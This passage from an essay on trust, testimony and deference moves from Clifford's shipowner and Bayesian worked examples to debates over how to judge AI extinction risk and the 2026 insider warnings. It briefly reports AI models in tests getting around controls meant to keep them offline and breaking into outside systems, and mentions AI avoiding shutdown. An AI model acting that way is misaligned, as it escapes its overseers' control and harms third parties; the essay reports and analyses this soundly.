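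Better rules can also help. The year before Clifford's essay appeared, after a campaign by the politician Samuel Plimsoll, Parliament required British ships to carry a line on the hull showing how deeply they could be loaded. But at first it let owners decide where to paint the line.

### A passenger and an inspector

Suppose an inspector tells one of the emigrants, before she boards, that the ship is unsound. She can ask Clifford's three questions about him. A rival shipping line may be paying him, he may never have been below deck, or he may condemn every old ship he sees. If he passes these tests, she should take the warning seriously, but she doesn't necessarily have to believe it.

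Suppose that 20 in 1,000 ships of this age are dangerously unsound, and that the inspector condemns 90 percent of the unsound ships and 10 percent of the sound ones. Of every 1,000 ships, he will condemn 18 unsound ones and 98 sound ones, so the chance that this condemned ship is unsound is 18 in 116, or about 16 percent. The passenger should think the ship is probably sound, but she should still stay on shore if she can, because a 16 percent chance that the ship is dangerous is far too high for an ordinary voyage.

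James would have found this division between belief and action hard to accept. He measured belief by willingness to act, and argued that whoever forbids us to believe in religion also forbids us to act as if it were true. But people buy fire insurance without believing their houses will burn down. Clifford was clearer on this point and wrote that it is often our duty to act on probabilities even when the evidence doesn't justify belief.

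The owner can work out when to act. Suppose that an overhaul costs 2,000 and would certainly prevent a sinking, and that losing the ship and everyone aboard would be a loss of 400,000. If *p* is his credence that she will sink without it, the overhaul is worth making when

*p* × 400,000 > 2,000

or whenever *p* is above 0.5 percent. He can be 99 percent confident that the ship will arrive and still have to pay for the overhaul. If it would remove only half of the danger, the threshold rises to 1 percent.

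A doubt far too weak to justify an overhaul can still justify an inquiry. Suppose a survey costs 100 and always shows whether the ship would sink. If the shipowner orders one and overhauls the ship only if it fails, he can expect to spend 100 + 2,000*p*. This is less than the expected loss from doing nothing, 400,000*p*, whenever *p* is above about 0.025 percent, or 1 in 4,000.

These sums have to include the passengers' losses. The owner's insurance covers the ship, so if he counts only his own money, he may never find either worth paying for.

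### Very small chances of enormous losses

The same reasoning can lead to absurd results. A stranger tells the owner that a sea god will drown everyone on earth unless he hands over 2,000. If that loss amounts to 400 trillion, he should pay whenever his credence in the threat is above 1 in 200 billion. Suppose it is only 1 in a trillion, so he refuses. The stranger then says that the god will also drown nine other inhabited worlds. If this makes the loss ten times as large and his credence stays the same, he should now pay, although the stranger has given him no more evidence.

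James made fun of a similar argument, Pascal's wager, according to which even a tiny chance of infinite happiness is a good enough reason to believe in God. He imagined a letter from the Mahdi, a prophesied leader in Islam, who promises infinite happiness to everyone who accepts him and darkness to everyone else. James thought the letter would not move his audience because the belief was "dead" for them, meaning they didn't see it as a real possibility. That explains why they would ignore the letter but doesn't show they would be right to.

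The owner has better reasons not to pay. He can't tell whether his credence in the sea god should be 1 in a trillion or a thousand times smaller, yet his decision depends entirely on this. His credence should also fall as the threat grows, since a liar can just as easily threaten more worlds. And he has about as much reason to think the god hates bribes and will drown everyone if he pays. Clifford made a related point about rival prophets, who can't all be right.

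Ignoring every small probability would be a mistake, though. Airlines are right to inspect their planes even though far fewer than one flight in a million ends in a fatal crash. They base their estimates on records of past accidents and knowledge of how parts fail. The owner's 0.5 percent could rest on the same kind of evidence, since he can find out how many ships of that age were lost. The reasoning becomes suspect when nothing supports the probability and the conclusion depends entirely on the size of the supposed loss.

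### What people owe one another after a warning

The people who give, repeat or ignore the inspector's warning owe different things:

- The inspector should say what he found, how he found it and how likely he thinks the ship is to sink. He should also mention anything he gains if people stay ashore.
- A passenger who repeats the warning should say where she heard it, make it sound no more certain than the inspector did, and pass on any correction.
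- Someone who ignores it should have a reason to think that it is wrong or that the risk is worth taking, and should not take that risk for others without telling them.

It is less obvious that everyone who notices a danger must speak up. In *The Duty to Object* (2018), Lackey compares the duty to object with charity, which leaves people some choice about when to give, and contrasts it with the stricter duty to keep a promise. She argues that the duty to object also varies with a person's social status. A ship's boy who might lose his job for complaining about the planks would then have a weaker duty to object than a well-known captain. The inspector has less choice than either, because he in effect promised to report what he finds when he took the job.

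Clifford went too far in calling a repeated statement worthless, because the passenger who repeats the warning may reach people who would not otherwise have heard it. But they could easily mistake her for a second witness. If another inspector, as reliable as the first, had independently condemned the ship, the chance that it was unsound would rise from 16 to 62 percent. Someone who mistakes the passenger's report for a second inspection will raise their estimate just as much, with no new evidence. She could also ruin an honest owner, as the agitators on Clifford's island tried to ruin the people they accused.

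A person who ignores the warning can sometimes defend his decision. *Higher-Order Evidence and the Duty to Double-Check* discusses a duty to recheck one's reasoning after a trustworthy source gives one grounds to doubt it. A passenger who does this and asks the inspector how often he is wrong may still decide that reaching America is worth a 16 percent chance of sailing in a dangerous ship. The owner can't make that decision for two hundred emigrants who have never heard of the inspector.

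## Working out AI risk for oneself

The shipowner could have ordered a survey, but nobody can inspect an AI system that doesn't exist yet, and experts on today's systems disagree about whether later ones could end humanity. *ASI existential risk*, a talk by the physicist Michael Nielsen (2025), discusses why they disagree so strongly. People who want an opinion have to adopt somebody else's or try to form their own.

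Much of the early debate about AI risk took place on the internet forums LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. (Effective altruism is a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money.) Forum members also argued about how much people should trust their own conclusions on such a strange subject.

### One vote among many

Gregory Lewis (2017), in *In defence of epistemic modesty*, argued that people should give their own conviction no more weight than that of any other equally good judge. In his example, Adam and Beatrice have discussed everything relevant to whether a tree is an oak, but Adam is still 0.8 confident that it is and Beatrice 0.4. An outsider who knew only that they were equally good judges would settle on 0.6. Over thousands of trees, averaging their estimates would work better than favouring either judge, so Lewis thinks Adam and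 Beatrice should settle on 0.6 too.

This is close to Elga's equal weight view, but Lewis extends it to crowds. Averaging many people's guesses helps for the same reason that averaging many readings from a bad thermometer does. If the errors are independent, the typical error of the average shrinks with the square root of the number of guesses, so the average of 100 guesses is typically ten times closer to the truth than a single guess.

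Where there are experts, Lewis's rule of thumb, which resembles Huemer's, is to believe what they agree on and to have little confidence in any answer if they disagree. Anyone who thinks the experts are biased has to explain why he is less biased. Anyone who thinks he has a new argument should show it to them and see whether they change their minds.

This rule is hard to apply to AI because people disagree about who the experts are. Lewis discusses a similar problem from the early 1940s. Specialists in explosives would probably have said that nobody was about to make a bomb many orders of magnitude more powerful than existing ones, while physicists on the Manhattan Project would have said the opposite. He suggests finding out whether the two groups had talked and which had changed its mind, or what a third party with access to both had decided.

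Someone looking for experts on AI risk could ask the people who build the systems or the people who study their dangers. Many who study the dangers chose that work because they were already worried, much as religious believers are more likely to specialise in the philosophy of religion. Lewis admits that modesty offers only "a counsel of despair" when nobody can tell which group is better placed to judge.

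Lewis's view also appears to count against itself, since few of the philosophers who study disagreement accept such strong modesty. A modest person should apparently defer to them and be less modest. Lewis doesn't apply his rule to itself, and he concedes that this exemption is inelegant.

### An amateur and the Bank of Japan

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong and had been warning about AI since the early 2000s, rejected such general rules in his book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017). He thought the trust experts deserve depends on what they gain by being right. An amateur should not expect to value a large company better than the stock market does, because anyone who could do so could get rich by trading, and the trading would correct the price. But Yudkowsky had been confident that the Bank of Japan was printing too little money, and nobody who noticed that mistake could profit by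 correcting it. The bank changed course in 2013, and he thought the results proved its critics right.

Scott Aaronson's *Review of “Inadequate Equilibria,” by Eliezer Yudkowsky* praises the book for its treatment of when one may act as if one knew better than leading experts. Aaronson is the computer scientist who accepted the proof of VP ≠ VNP because Lean had checked it. A reader commenting on the book's last chapter, *Against Shooting Yourself in the Foot*, summed up the answer as to judge case by case and avoid general rules about experts, and added that this seems fairly obvious.

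It is less obvious how to judge a case well. Lewis replies that bad incentives seldom make experts worse than outsiders. For example, drug companies want favourable trials whether or not their drugs work, but it is easier to get one with a drug that does. He also looked at people with a reputation for spotting experts' mistakes, and thought they were right more often than chance but less than half the time. Some economists had already been making Yudkowsky's criticism of Japanese monetary policy, so his success is partly evidence that he chose the right economists to believe.

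Every side of the AI debate has bad incentives. Companies profit from building the systems, and people who study the danger get more funding if others fear it. Yudkowsky's method would require working out which incentive distorts opinion more, and that may be as hard as the original question.

### Refusing to be persuaded

A friend of the blogger Scott Alexander complained that he couldn't hire people with the basic skill of believing arguments, which meant accepting the conclusion of a valid argument even when it was unwelcome. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, Alexander (2013) defended people who lack this skill. Immanuel Velikovsky and other writers had convinced him of wild new accounts of ancient history. Then he read their critics, who also convinced him, and then the replies to the critics. He decided that finding an argument on this subject convincing was no evidence that it was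 correct, and that he would believe the professors.

Suppose one in 100 such books is right, and the reader would find 90 percent of the right ones and 80 percent of the wrong ones convincing. Of 10,000 books, 90 right ones and 7,920 wrong ones would convince him. A book that convinces him therefore has about a 1.1 percent chance of being right, barely more than the 1 percent chance it had before he read it.

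This policy of ignoring arguments works for ancient history because people can defer to professors. Someone who ignores every argument about AI keeps his original opinion or gradually adopts that of the people around him. In 2022 an AI safety researcher could write that most of the world thought the subject was nonsense. By the autumn of 2026, after a series of public warnings, the news was covering it widely. A person who followed common opinion would have changed his mind in those years without assessing a single argument.

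Alexander treats AI as a subject he can judge for himself. In October 2026 he challenged the psychologist Steven Pinker, who had argued that AI might not be so dangerous, to a public debate. Pinker preferred to answer in writing. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) agreed that debates in person are a bad way to find the truth, but said he had proposed one because he thought Pinker's public writing on the subject was dishonourable. A reader who finds both men's letters convincing is in the position Alexander was in with Velikovsky, but has no agreed body of experts to ask.

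### Two numbers for one question

If everyone deferred, nobody would discover anything. To avoid this, Lewis proposes that a person keep two credences for the same question. One is her own impression, based on the evidence and arguments as she sees them. The other also takes account of what other people think, and is the one she should act on. For example, Adam's own impression might be that a tree is 0.8 likely to be an oak, while his credence all things considered is 0.6. A comment on a forum copy of *In defence of epistemic modesty* traces the distinction to the discussion of a 2008 post by Hal Finney about how to name beliefs.

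People mislead others when they report only an estimate that already includes someone else's opinion. Suppose Beatrice has moved from 0.4 to 0.6 after hearing Adam's estimate of 0.8, and tells Charlie only her new figure. Charlie's own impression is 0.4, so he averages 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 and gets 0.6. If she had told him her original impression, he would have got 0.53. Adam's opinion counts one and a half times in Charlie's 0.6 because it was already part of Beatrice's figure.

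When people announce opinions that already defer to others, a large group can become much less accurate. A later comment on *In defence of epistemic modesty* describes a simulation in which people take turns estimating a cow's weight. Each person announces a weighted average of their own observation and the earlier announcements, and the more they defer, the more slowly the crowd approaches the truth. With this formula, if everyone after the first person gives the earlier announcements 80 percent of the weight, the average of 100 announcements is only about as accurate as five independent guesses. If they had announced their own observations and deferred only in private, the crowd could have used all 100 observations.

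The economist Scott Sumner, whom Lewis quotes, seems to do something like this. He argues for his own economic theories as a "worker ant" nudging the profession towards the truth, but says that a dictator who shared his opinions should carry out the consensus policy.

Averaging one's own estimate with the experts' needs care when the stakes are also in dispute. A comment on the forum post *Ingroup deference* imagines someone who gives her plan a 90 percent chance of earning $1,000, while experts give it a 10 percent chance of earning $100. Suppose she trusts herself and the experts equally. If she averages the chances and the sums separately, she gets a 50 percent chance of $550, which is worth $275. But the plan is worth $900 if she is right and $10 if they are, so its expected value is $455. Her mistake would lead her to wrongly reject the plan at a price of $400. To avoid it, she has to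 calculate the plan's value on each view and then average the results. Someone deciding whether to work on AI safety has the same problem, because the work matters most if the people who worry are right.

### Holes in bed nets

Holden Karnofsky, who helped found the charity evaluator GiveWell, says that 99 percent of what he believes rests on some form of trust. For example, he brushes his teeth twice a day but has never read a study about it. But in *Minimal-trust investigations*, Karnofsky (2021) recommends occasionally suspending that trust and investigating one narrow question until one can keep up with the experts on it.

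Karnofsky's main example is whether insecticide-treated bed nets are a cheap way to prevent malaria. The standard review of the evidence reported that they saved 5.6 lives a year for every 1,000 children protected. He read the review and many of the original studies. In some of the studies, staff had visited homes daily or weekly to make sure people were using the nets, which charities don't do. The latest randomised study had finished in 2001, and none had tested the longer-lasting nets that charities now hand out. Mosquitoes might also have become resistant to the insecticide since then.

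So he and his colleagues collected surveys of how people used their nets, read manufacturers' descriptions and visited homes, where many older nets had holes. Some people told them that malaria fell wherever nets arrived. In at least one case, the figures behind this claim were estimates that assumed nets reduce malaria. That reasoning was even more plainly circular than Roxanne's trust in her fuel gauge. Karnofsky thought that people used their nets properly perhaps 60 to 80 percent of the time and that the case for nets held up fairly well. For most charities that GiveWell investigated, the same kind of work left much more doubt.

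Such investigations take far too long to do often, but they help Karnofsky choose whom to trust. He learns a small part of a subject, finds people who reason well about that part, and relies on them for the rest. This is a better test than how clearly people explain things, because he can catch their mistakes.

It is also harder to apply to AI risk, because the parts an outsider can check mostly concern what present systems do. (Karnofsky listed replicating an AI experiment among the things he wished he had time for.) A researcher could explain very well how a current model works and still have no special insight into whether a far more capable one would be dangerous.

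### Steps marked "sorry"

Buck Shlegeris (2020), in *Some thoughts on deference and inside-view models*, proposed a less demanding exercise. When he first heard about AI safety, the argument that persuaded him was roughly that superintelligent AI would matter enormously and that nobody knew how to give it a good goal. He later noticed that he had been relying on assumptions he hadn't known he needed to defend. AI systems might instead become powerful gradually, another technology might transform the world first, and research might be useless until people knew how the dangerous systems would work. He thought all these objections had good answers.

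Shlegeris takes his remedy from Lean and similar proof-checking programs. A mathematician who hasn't yet proved a step in Lean can write "sorry" in its place, and Lean will check the other steps as if that one were proved. He suggests treating arguments about the world the same way. Someone may go on believing a step because the philosopher Nick Bostrom says so, provided she marks it as a "sorry". She then knows what kind of news should change her mind.

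Shlegeris also wrote that people generally have better opinions the longer they have been in the effective altruism movement. Richard Ngo replied in a comment that this doesn't hold on subjects where the movement is systematically wrong, and that its members wouldn't notice because they would share the mistake. If the movement is systematically wrong about AI risk, a newcomer who fills her gaps by asking experienced members will become more confident without becoming better informed.

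### Learning the subject from people who believe it

Owen Cotton-Barratt (2022), in *Deferring*, thinks deference is most useful to beginners, who should assume that a teacher is right while being very curious about why. It also suits important questions where one only needs an answer. It works badly when the adviser doesn't know enough about one's situation, or when long chains of people repeat an opinion that very few of them formed for themselves. Like McMyler, he separates believing someone from obeying them, and he thinks organisations damage their members' judgment by expecting them to believe in a plan as well as carry it out.

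When Neel Nanda entered AI safety, people told him that he needed an "inside view", a chain of reasoning from sensible starting points that didn't depend on anyone's say-so. He writes in *How I Formed My Own Views About AI Safety* (2022) that he thought he had to settle whether the danger was real, and which research was best, before he graduated. This made him so anxious that he nearly gave up on the field. Three internships helped him more than thinking alone did, because he could ask researchers why their work mattered and repeat their answers in his own words until they agreed he had understood.

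Nanda doubts that having his own view makes him more accurate. He says he can easily find people who are cleverer than he is and have thought about a question for longer. He values his own views mainly because they motivate him and improve his research. Suppose ten good researchers all believe different things. He might give each a 10 percent chance of being right, but he would get much more done by picking one and fully adopting that person's outlook. For big decisions, he defers to others a lot.

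This fits Lewis's two numbers well, although Nanda's own impression also contains a lot of deference. In his more detailed account of the danger, he still assumed that AI as capable as people would arrive, that it would come from deep learning, and that it would have reasons to seek power. *Why should I have opinions about AI timelines*, a LessWrong post about when such AI might arrive, likewise concludes that deferring well takes a lot of thought about the question itself.

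Ada-Maaria Hyvärinen studied the same arguments and reached no view. She was a data scientist in Finland with a master's degree in computer science, several years' experience of machine learning, and many friends in effective altruism who worried about AI. For years she told them that she didn't know enough to have an opinion, then that she wasn't clever enough to help, and then that other dangers mattered more. In *How I failed to form views on AI safety* (2022), she describes reading two of the three usually recommended books and taking a course. Afterwards she could explain why an intelligent machine wouldn't automatically share human values, but she still couldn't say why other people were convinced and she was not.

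Between reading the books and taking the course, she had asked her friends what they had read before they were convinced. The most common answer was that they had always found the subject important and had started reading for that reason. Her sample was small, but it suggests that reading may not be what persuaded well-read believers, so counting them could mislead. Three people on the course who already knew machine learning named Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as a deep influence. The book had made her take the risk less seriously, partly because it discussed the values of aliens in other universes.

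Meanwhile, other people had been deferring to Hyvärinen. One friend told her they had become less worried about AI because she knew the field and didn't seem to think the danger important. Her doubts meant only that she had no opinion, but the friend had taken them as an expert's judgment against the danger.

She also found she was afraid of the answer. If she decided the risk was unimportant, she would have to conclude that a movement she loved, which promised to follow the evidence, had made an enormous mistake, and she might feel obliged to leave it.

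### Gowers's unread books

The British mathematician Timothy Gowers writes in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (16 October 2026) that he had avoided the subject partly because he feared that believing in the danger might give him duties he didn't want. If he came to think there was a 30 percent chance that AI would kill everyone within five years, he wasn't sure he could look his one-year-old grandson in the face without making a big effort to prevent it.

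Gowers had done this before. Someone once told him that nobody could read *Animal Liberation*, by the philosopher Peter Singer, without becoming a vegetarian. He never read it and went on eating meat, feeling only slightly uncomfortable. Much later he cut down on meat because of climate change, and then found that he cared more about the animals too. He seems to have found Singer's concern easier to accept once it no longer meant changing what he ate.

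Clifford would have condemned Gowers for avoiding the book. But Gowers wasn't responsible for a ship's passengers, so his avoidance put others at much less risk than the shipowner's did, and he stopped avoiding it voluntarily. Right after receiving a Fields Medal that summer, Jacob Tsimerman had announced that he was leaving mathematical research for AI safety. He then founded the Mathematical AI Safety Institute and asked Gowers, also a Fields Medallist, to join its advisory panel. Gowers accepted because he didn't know how worried he should be and decided it was time to find out.

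He argues that if mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1 percent, they would save over eight million lives on average. That is right if he means 0.1 percentage points, since there are more than eight billion people. But nobody knows whether mathematicians can do this, and the figure depends entirely on it, just as the shipowner's decision about the sea god depended on a probability he could not estimate. The argument is a better reason to read about the problem for a few weeks than to devote a career to it.

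Gowers describes big disputes as having layers. The first layer is the objections that occur to people straight away, the second is the standard answers to them, the third is the replies to those answers, and so on. He finds it disheartening when people who deny climate change use a first-layer argument whose answer anyone could find in seconds. He came to see that his own objections to AI risk had been of this kind.

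In January 2025 Gowers recorded a three-hour conversation with Yudkowsky, who wanted a well-known scientist to press him on AI risk. Gowers mainly argued that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill everyone, and he questioned whether it would have any. The recording was never released, and he suspects this was because he offered little beyond first-layer arguments. Nielsen's talk suggests one reply to Gowers's objection. Nielsen thinks the fundamental danger is the power that superintelligent AI would confer, including the power to make other dangerous technologies, and people could misuse that power even if the AI wanted nothing.

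While Gowers was writing, another mathematician, Jessica Wang, gave him *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. He had been avoiding it for the same reason he had avoided Singer's book. He finished it within a day, found it better than he had expected, and used it to organise his thoughts.

An objection can have a standard answer without that answer being good. Velikovsky, for example, had replies to his critics. Gowers had mostly acquired an undercutting defeater. If he had thought the risk was small because AI would have no wants, a good answer to that argument would remove his reason for thinking so, but it wouldn't necessarily show that the risk is large. He would still know, as he did before, that many very intelligent people were worried and that he had thought about the matter much less than they had.

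He also still depended on others for much of what he considered. Friends who were already worried had led him to the book and to a paper by Tsimerman and the mathematician Andrew Critch on ways that AI might kill everyone. Gowers claims no originality, and says he finds it hard to separate what he has read from what he has worked out. Someone who already knows Yudkowsky and Soares's case should therefore not count his reaction as independent confirmation of it. His reaction is still some evidence that the case contains no obvious blunder, since he is very good at finding holes in arguments.

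Gowers refuses to tell readers what to conclude because he is too uncertain. He writes for people at the stage he had recently left, and hopes that those who dismiss the risk for first-layer reasons will see that those reasons have been answered and that they need replies to the answers. This makes him something like Jäger's Socratic authority, who improves other people's reasons without giving them a conclusion. Readers can defer to him only on whether the question deserves their time.

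Sebastian Benthall went through the question himself a month earlier and stayed sceptical. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, starts from a standard way of breaking down a risk:

R = H × E × V

Here H is the probability of the hazard, E is the value of what is exposed, and V is how vulnerable it is to the hazard. He accepts that the exposure could be every human life from some point in the next decade until the sun burns out. He mainly objects that "AI" is too vague to name a hazard, and he thinks more ordinary losses are far more likely. He also points out that the latest warnings came just as AI companies were preparing to sell shares to the public.

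The companies' interest is a good reason to check what they say, but it doesn't explain why someone like Tsimerman would give up mathematics. And by Benthall's own formula, a less likely hazard can still be the greater risk. If ordinary losses are 1,000 times as likely as extinction but extinction would be 10,000 times as bad, extinction contributes ten times as much to the total. His complaint about vagueness is stronger, since nobody can estimate H without knowing what it refers to. Critch and Tsimerman try to answer it in their paper by classifying the ways AI might kill everyone and giving example scenarios for each.

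## The extinction warnings of September 2026

A newspaper reader in September 2026 had less time than Gowers to decide how worried to be about AI. On Tuesday 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage when a language model learns from enormous amounts of text. He wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives". Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces another post, in which he said that those who build AI sincerely think it "could kill us all" by 2030. He added that many senior people chose their words to sound sensible in the press but expressed fear to him.

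Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems behave as people want), soon replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI will kill all humans within the next decade above 10 percent. He also wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure they are under, but never called it fake. Coxon said that researchers carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop.

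The two men made different claims that are easy to confuse. Coxon reported what his colleagues think *could* happen by 2030, without saying how likely they think it is. Hubinger gave a probability, but it covered the years up to 2036 and was only his personal opinion.

Other insiders agreed in public over the next two days. Anna Wang, who had moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic, wrote that such fears were common among her peers. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI didn't know how likely extinction was, but thought humanity would need luck at the current pace. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI, told the BBC that 10 percent was a reasonable estimate. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Pentagon rejected the warning.

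Similar warnings had appeared before. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) contains a one-sentence statement calling reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, comparable to preventing pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, but Meta's leaders did not. The statement gave no probability, so people who put the risk at 1 percent and people who put it at 50 percent could both sign it. By contrast, Hubinger, whose job was to help prevent the disaster, gave the public a number.

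### What the public believed

Many American voters already thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct before Coxon resigned. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters in late May and early June, in which 27 percent said extinction was likely but only 6 percent named AI as one of their two most important issues. At least three quarters of those who expected extinction therefore left AI out of their top two issues. William James measured belief by willingness to act, so he might have doubted that these voters believed it at all.

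At the end of September, 73 percent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, according to the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Comparing this figure with the earlier 27 percent doesn't measure the effect of the warnings, because people can be concerned about something they consider unlikely. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* is a better guide to how opinion has changed since 2023. The share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42 to 61 percent, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 percent. Both groups could hear the same scientists, so the difference may depend on whom they trust.

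In a Quinnipiac poll, 74 percent of respondents said they had little or no trust in the heads of AI companies, so few people can have been deferring to them. In the same month, the polling centre AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 adults, of whom 64 percent thought AI was developing too quickly and only 8 percent too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

### What insiders can see

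Coxon and Hubinger were much better placed to know some of the things they said than others.

| Claim | Could they observe it? |
|---|---|
| Many colleagues fear that AI could kill everyone | Yes, by talking to them |
| Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence | Yes, at least in Hubinger's case, since he leads the work |
| AI models broke into outside systems during tests | Yes, and outsiders can read reports about it |
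| The companies' safety work is inadequate | Partly, but it depends on how great the danger is |
| The risk of extinction within a decade is above 10 percent | No, because it depends on systems that nobody has built yet |

Even what insiders observe needs interpretation. In July, OpenAI models in a cybersecurity test got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Coxon said this helped prompt him to speak out. In *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, Hall describes similar incidents at Anthropic. The company at first called them failures of operations more than of alignment, but in September, after finding another, it put more emphasis on the models' own recklessness.

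Artem Dinaburg, chief research scientist at the security company Trail of Bits, told Hall that these had generally been security incidents and that better security practices might be the most attainable remedy. He would not predict the future, and admitted that alignment looked much harder than his own work. Nidhi Aggarwal of HackerOne, another security company, was more worried, because 10,000 AI agents working together could keep probing a system until they found a way in. Both were discussing what AI systems can do to computers now, and neither estimated the chance of extinction.

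Everyone in this dispute has something to gain. AI companies might profit from frightening people, since a machine that could end civilisation must be very powerful, and Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public. Safety researchers get more money and attention if others share their fears, and security companies have better security to sell. But Coxon gave up his job, and Hubinger embarrassed his employer by admitting that it had no plan. Drake Thomas, also of Anthropic, wrote that he would give up all his shares in the company for a 1 percent better chance of survival. That statement doesn't bind him, but it is unlikely to have been meant to promote the shares. These are good reasons to think that the insiders meant what they said, though they could still be wrong.

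### Whether experts agree

Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). Of these, 78 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21 percent had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same means, such as avoiding shutdown. The experts fell into two groups, one seeing AI as a tool that people can control and the other as an agent that they may not be able to control. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with the main ideas in AI safety.

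Many sceptics had perhaps not heard the arguments. But people who are already worried have more reason to learn the vocabulary, and Hyvärinen, the Finnish data scientist, learned it without being persuaded. The 78 percent also agreed only to a weak claim, since an expert who puts the risk at 1 percent could well think researchers should be concerned about it.

For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The median researcher gave a 5 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance, so Hubinger's figure is high but not extreme.

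In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 at 3 percent. The median superforecaster, someone with an outstanding record of predicting events such as elections, put it at 0.38 percent. Both groups underestimated how fast AI would improve. The median expert expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030 and the median superforecaster in 2035, but AI systems reached that standard in 2025. That error is a reason to put less weight on the 0.38 percent, although underestimating AI's progress isn't the same as underestimating its danger.

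### Philip Ball's objection

The British science writer Philip Ball thinks journalists did not question the insiders enough. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, accepts that Coxon and Hubinger were sincere, but argues that working in the industry makes people less reliable about such matters. When CNN asked Coxon how AI might cause extinction, he pointed to the Hugging Face breach, which Ball could have done without inside knowledge. Nobody seemed curious about how Hubinger had arrived at his number.

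Ball's longer essay, *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, suggests how insiders might go wrong. He thinks that technology companies have cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose inventions most people can't understand, and that they now believe it themselves. Someone who thinks AI is the product of special genius will expect it to be extraordinarily powerful, for good or ill. Ball is equally scornful of a forecast by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that AI could eliminate all disease in a decade or so. He could also have cited Hinton, who said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, though hospitals still employ many of them.

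Ball is right that building AI and forecasting its effects require different skills. But his argument is an undercutting defeater, which means that if it succeeds, it removes the support that insiders' opinions gave to a high estimate without supporting a low one. It would apply just as well to insiders who dismiss the danger, such as Yann LeCun, who for years led AI research at Meta. It also doesn't explain why some people outside the companies are worried, such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, university professors who both signed the 2023 statement. In a poll by YouGov, 43 percent of people who had worked in technology were concerned that some technology would end the human race, compared with 41 percent of all Americans. Few of the technology workers can have built advanced AI, but the figures don't suggest that the industry in general makes people fearful.

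Ball also cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who points out that OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally prevent hacking and had accidentally left its model a route to the internet. She says the staff could have switched the model off at any time if they had been paying attention. This is a good answer to anyone who pictures a machine breaking free of human control, but it also supports Coxon's charge that the company was not acting responsibly.

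Hubinger's number seems "plucked out of thin air" to Ball, but people often have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened, and "almost zero" is also such an estimate. Ball's question is still fair, because someone who issues a warning should explain how he reached it. Hubinger could have said which assumptions his estimate depends on and what would make him lower it.

Ball also worries, as does the science policy expert Jack Stilgoe, that talk of extinction distracts people from fraud, deepfakes and other present harms. The warnings don't seem to have distracted Quinnipiac's respondents much. Three weeks later, 52 percent were more concerned about people using AI to do harm, and 33 percent about AI agents doing harm by themselves.

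### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information, and denied punishing them for raising safety concerns. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, although talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

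A newspaper reader can't tell which account is true, because she can't see the messages and both sides have reputations to protect. Both accounts could also be partly true, since a person can break a rule about sensitive information while raising a genuine concern.

Whoever is right, other employees may conclude that speaking up is risky, which affects what outsiders can learn from their silence. If half of a company's 1,000 researchers think the danger is grave, but only one in ten of those would say so publicly, 50 people speak and 950 stay silent. Of the silent ones, 450, or 47 percent, think the danger is grave, so silence is almost no evidence that a researcher is unworried. If eight in ten of the worried researchers would speak, only 17 percent of the silent ones would be worried, and silence would be reassuring.

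For the same reason, readers should be careful about the people who do speak. If speaking is risky, those who do it are probably sincere, but they are also likely to be the most frightened, and colleagues who think the fears are exaggerated may have their own reasons for keeping quiet. Anonymous surveys are a better guide to what researchers as a whole believe.

### Reasons to trust the speakers

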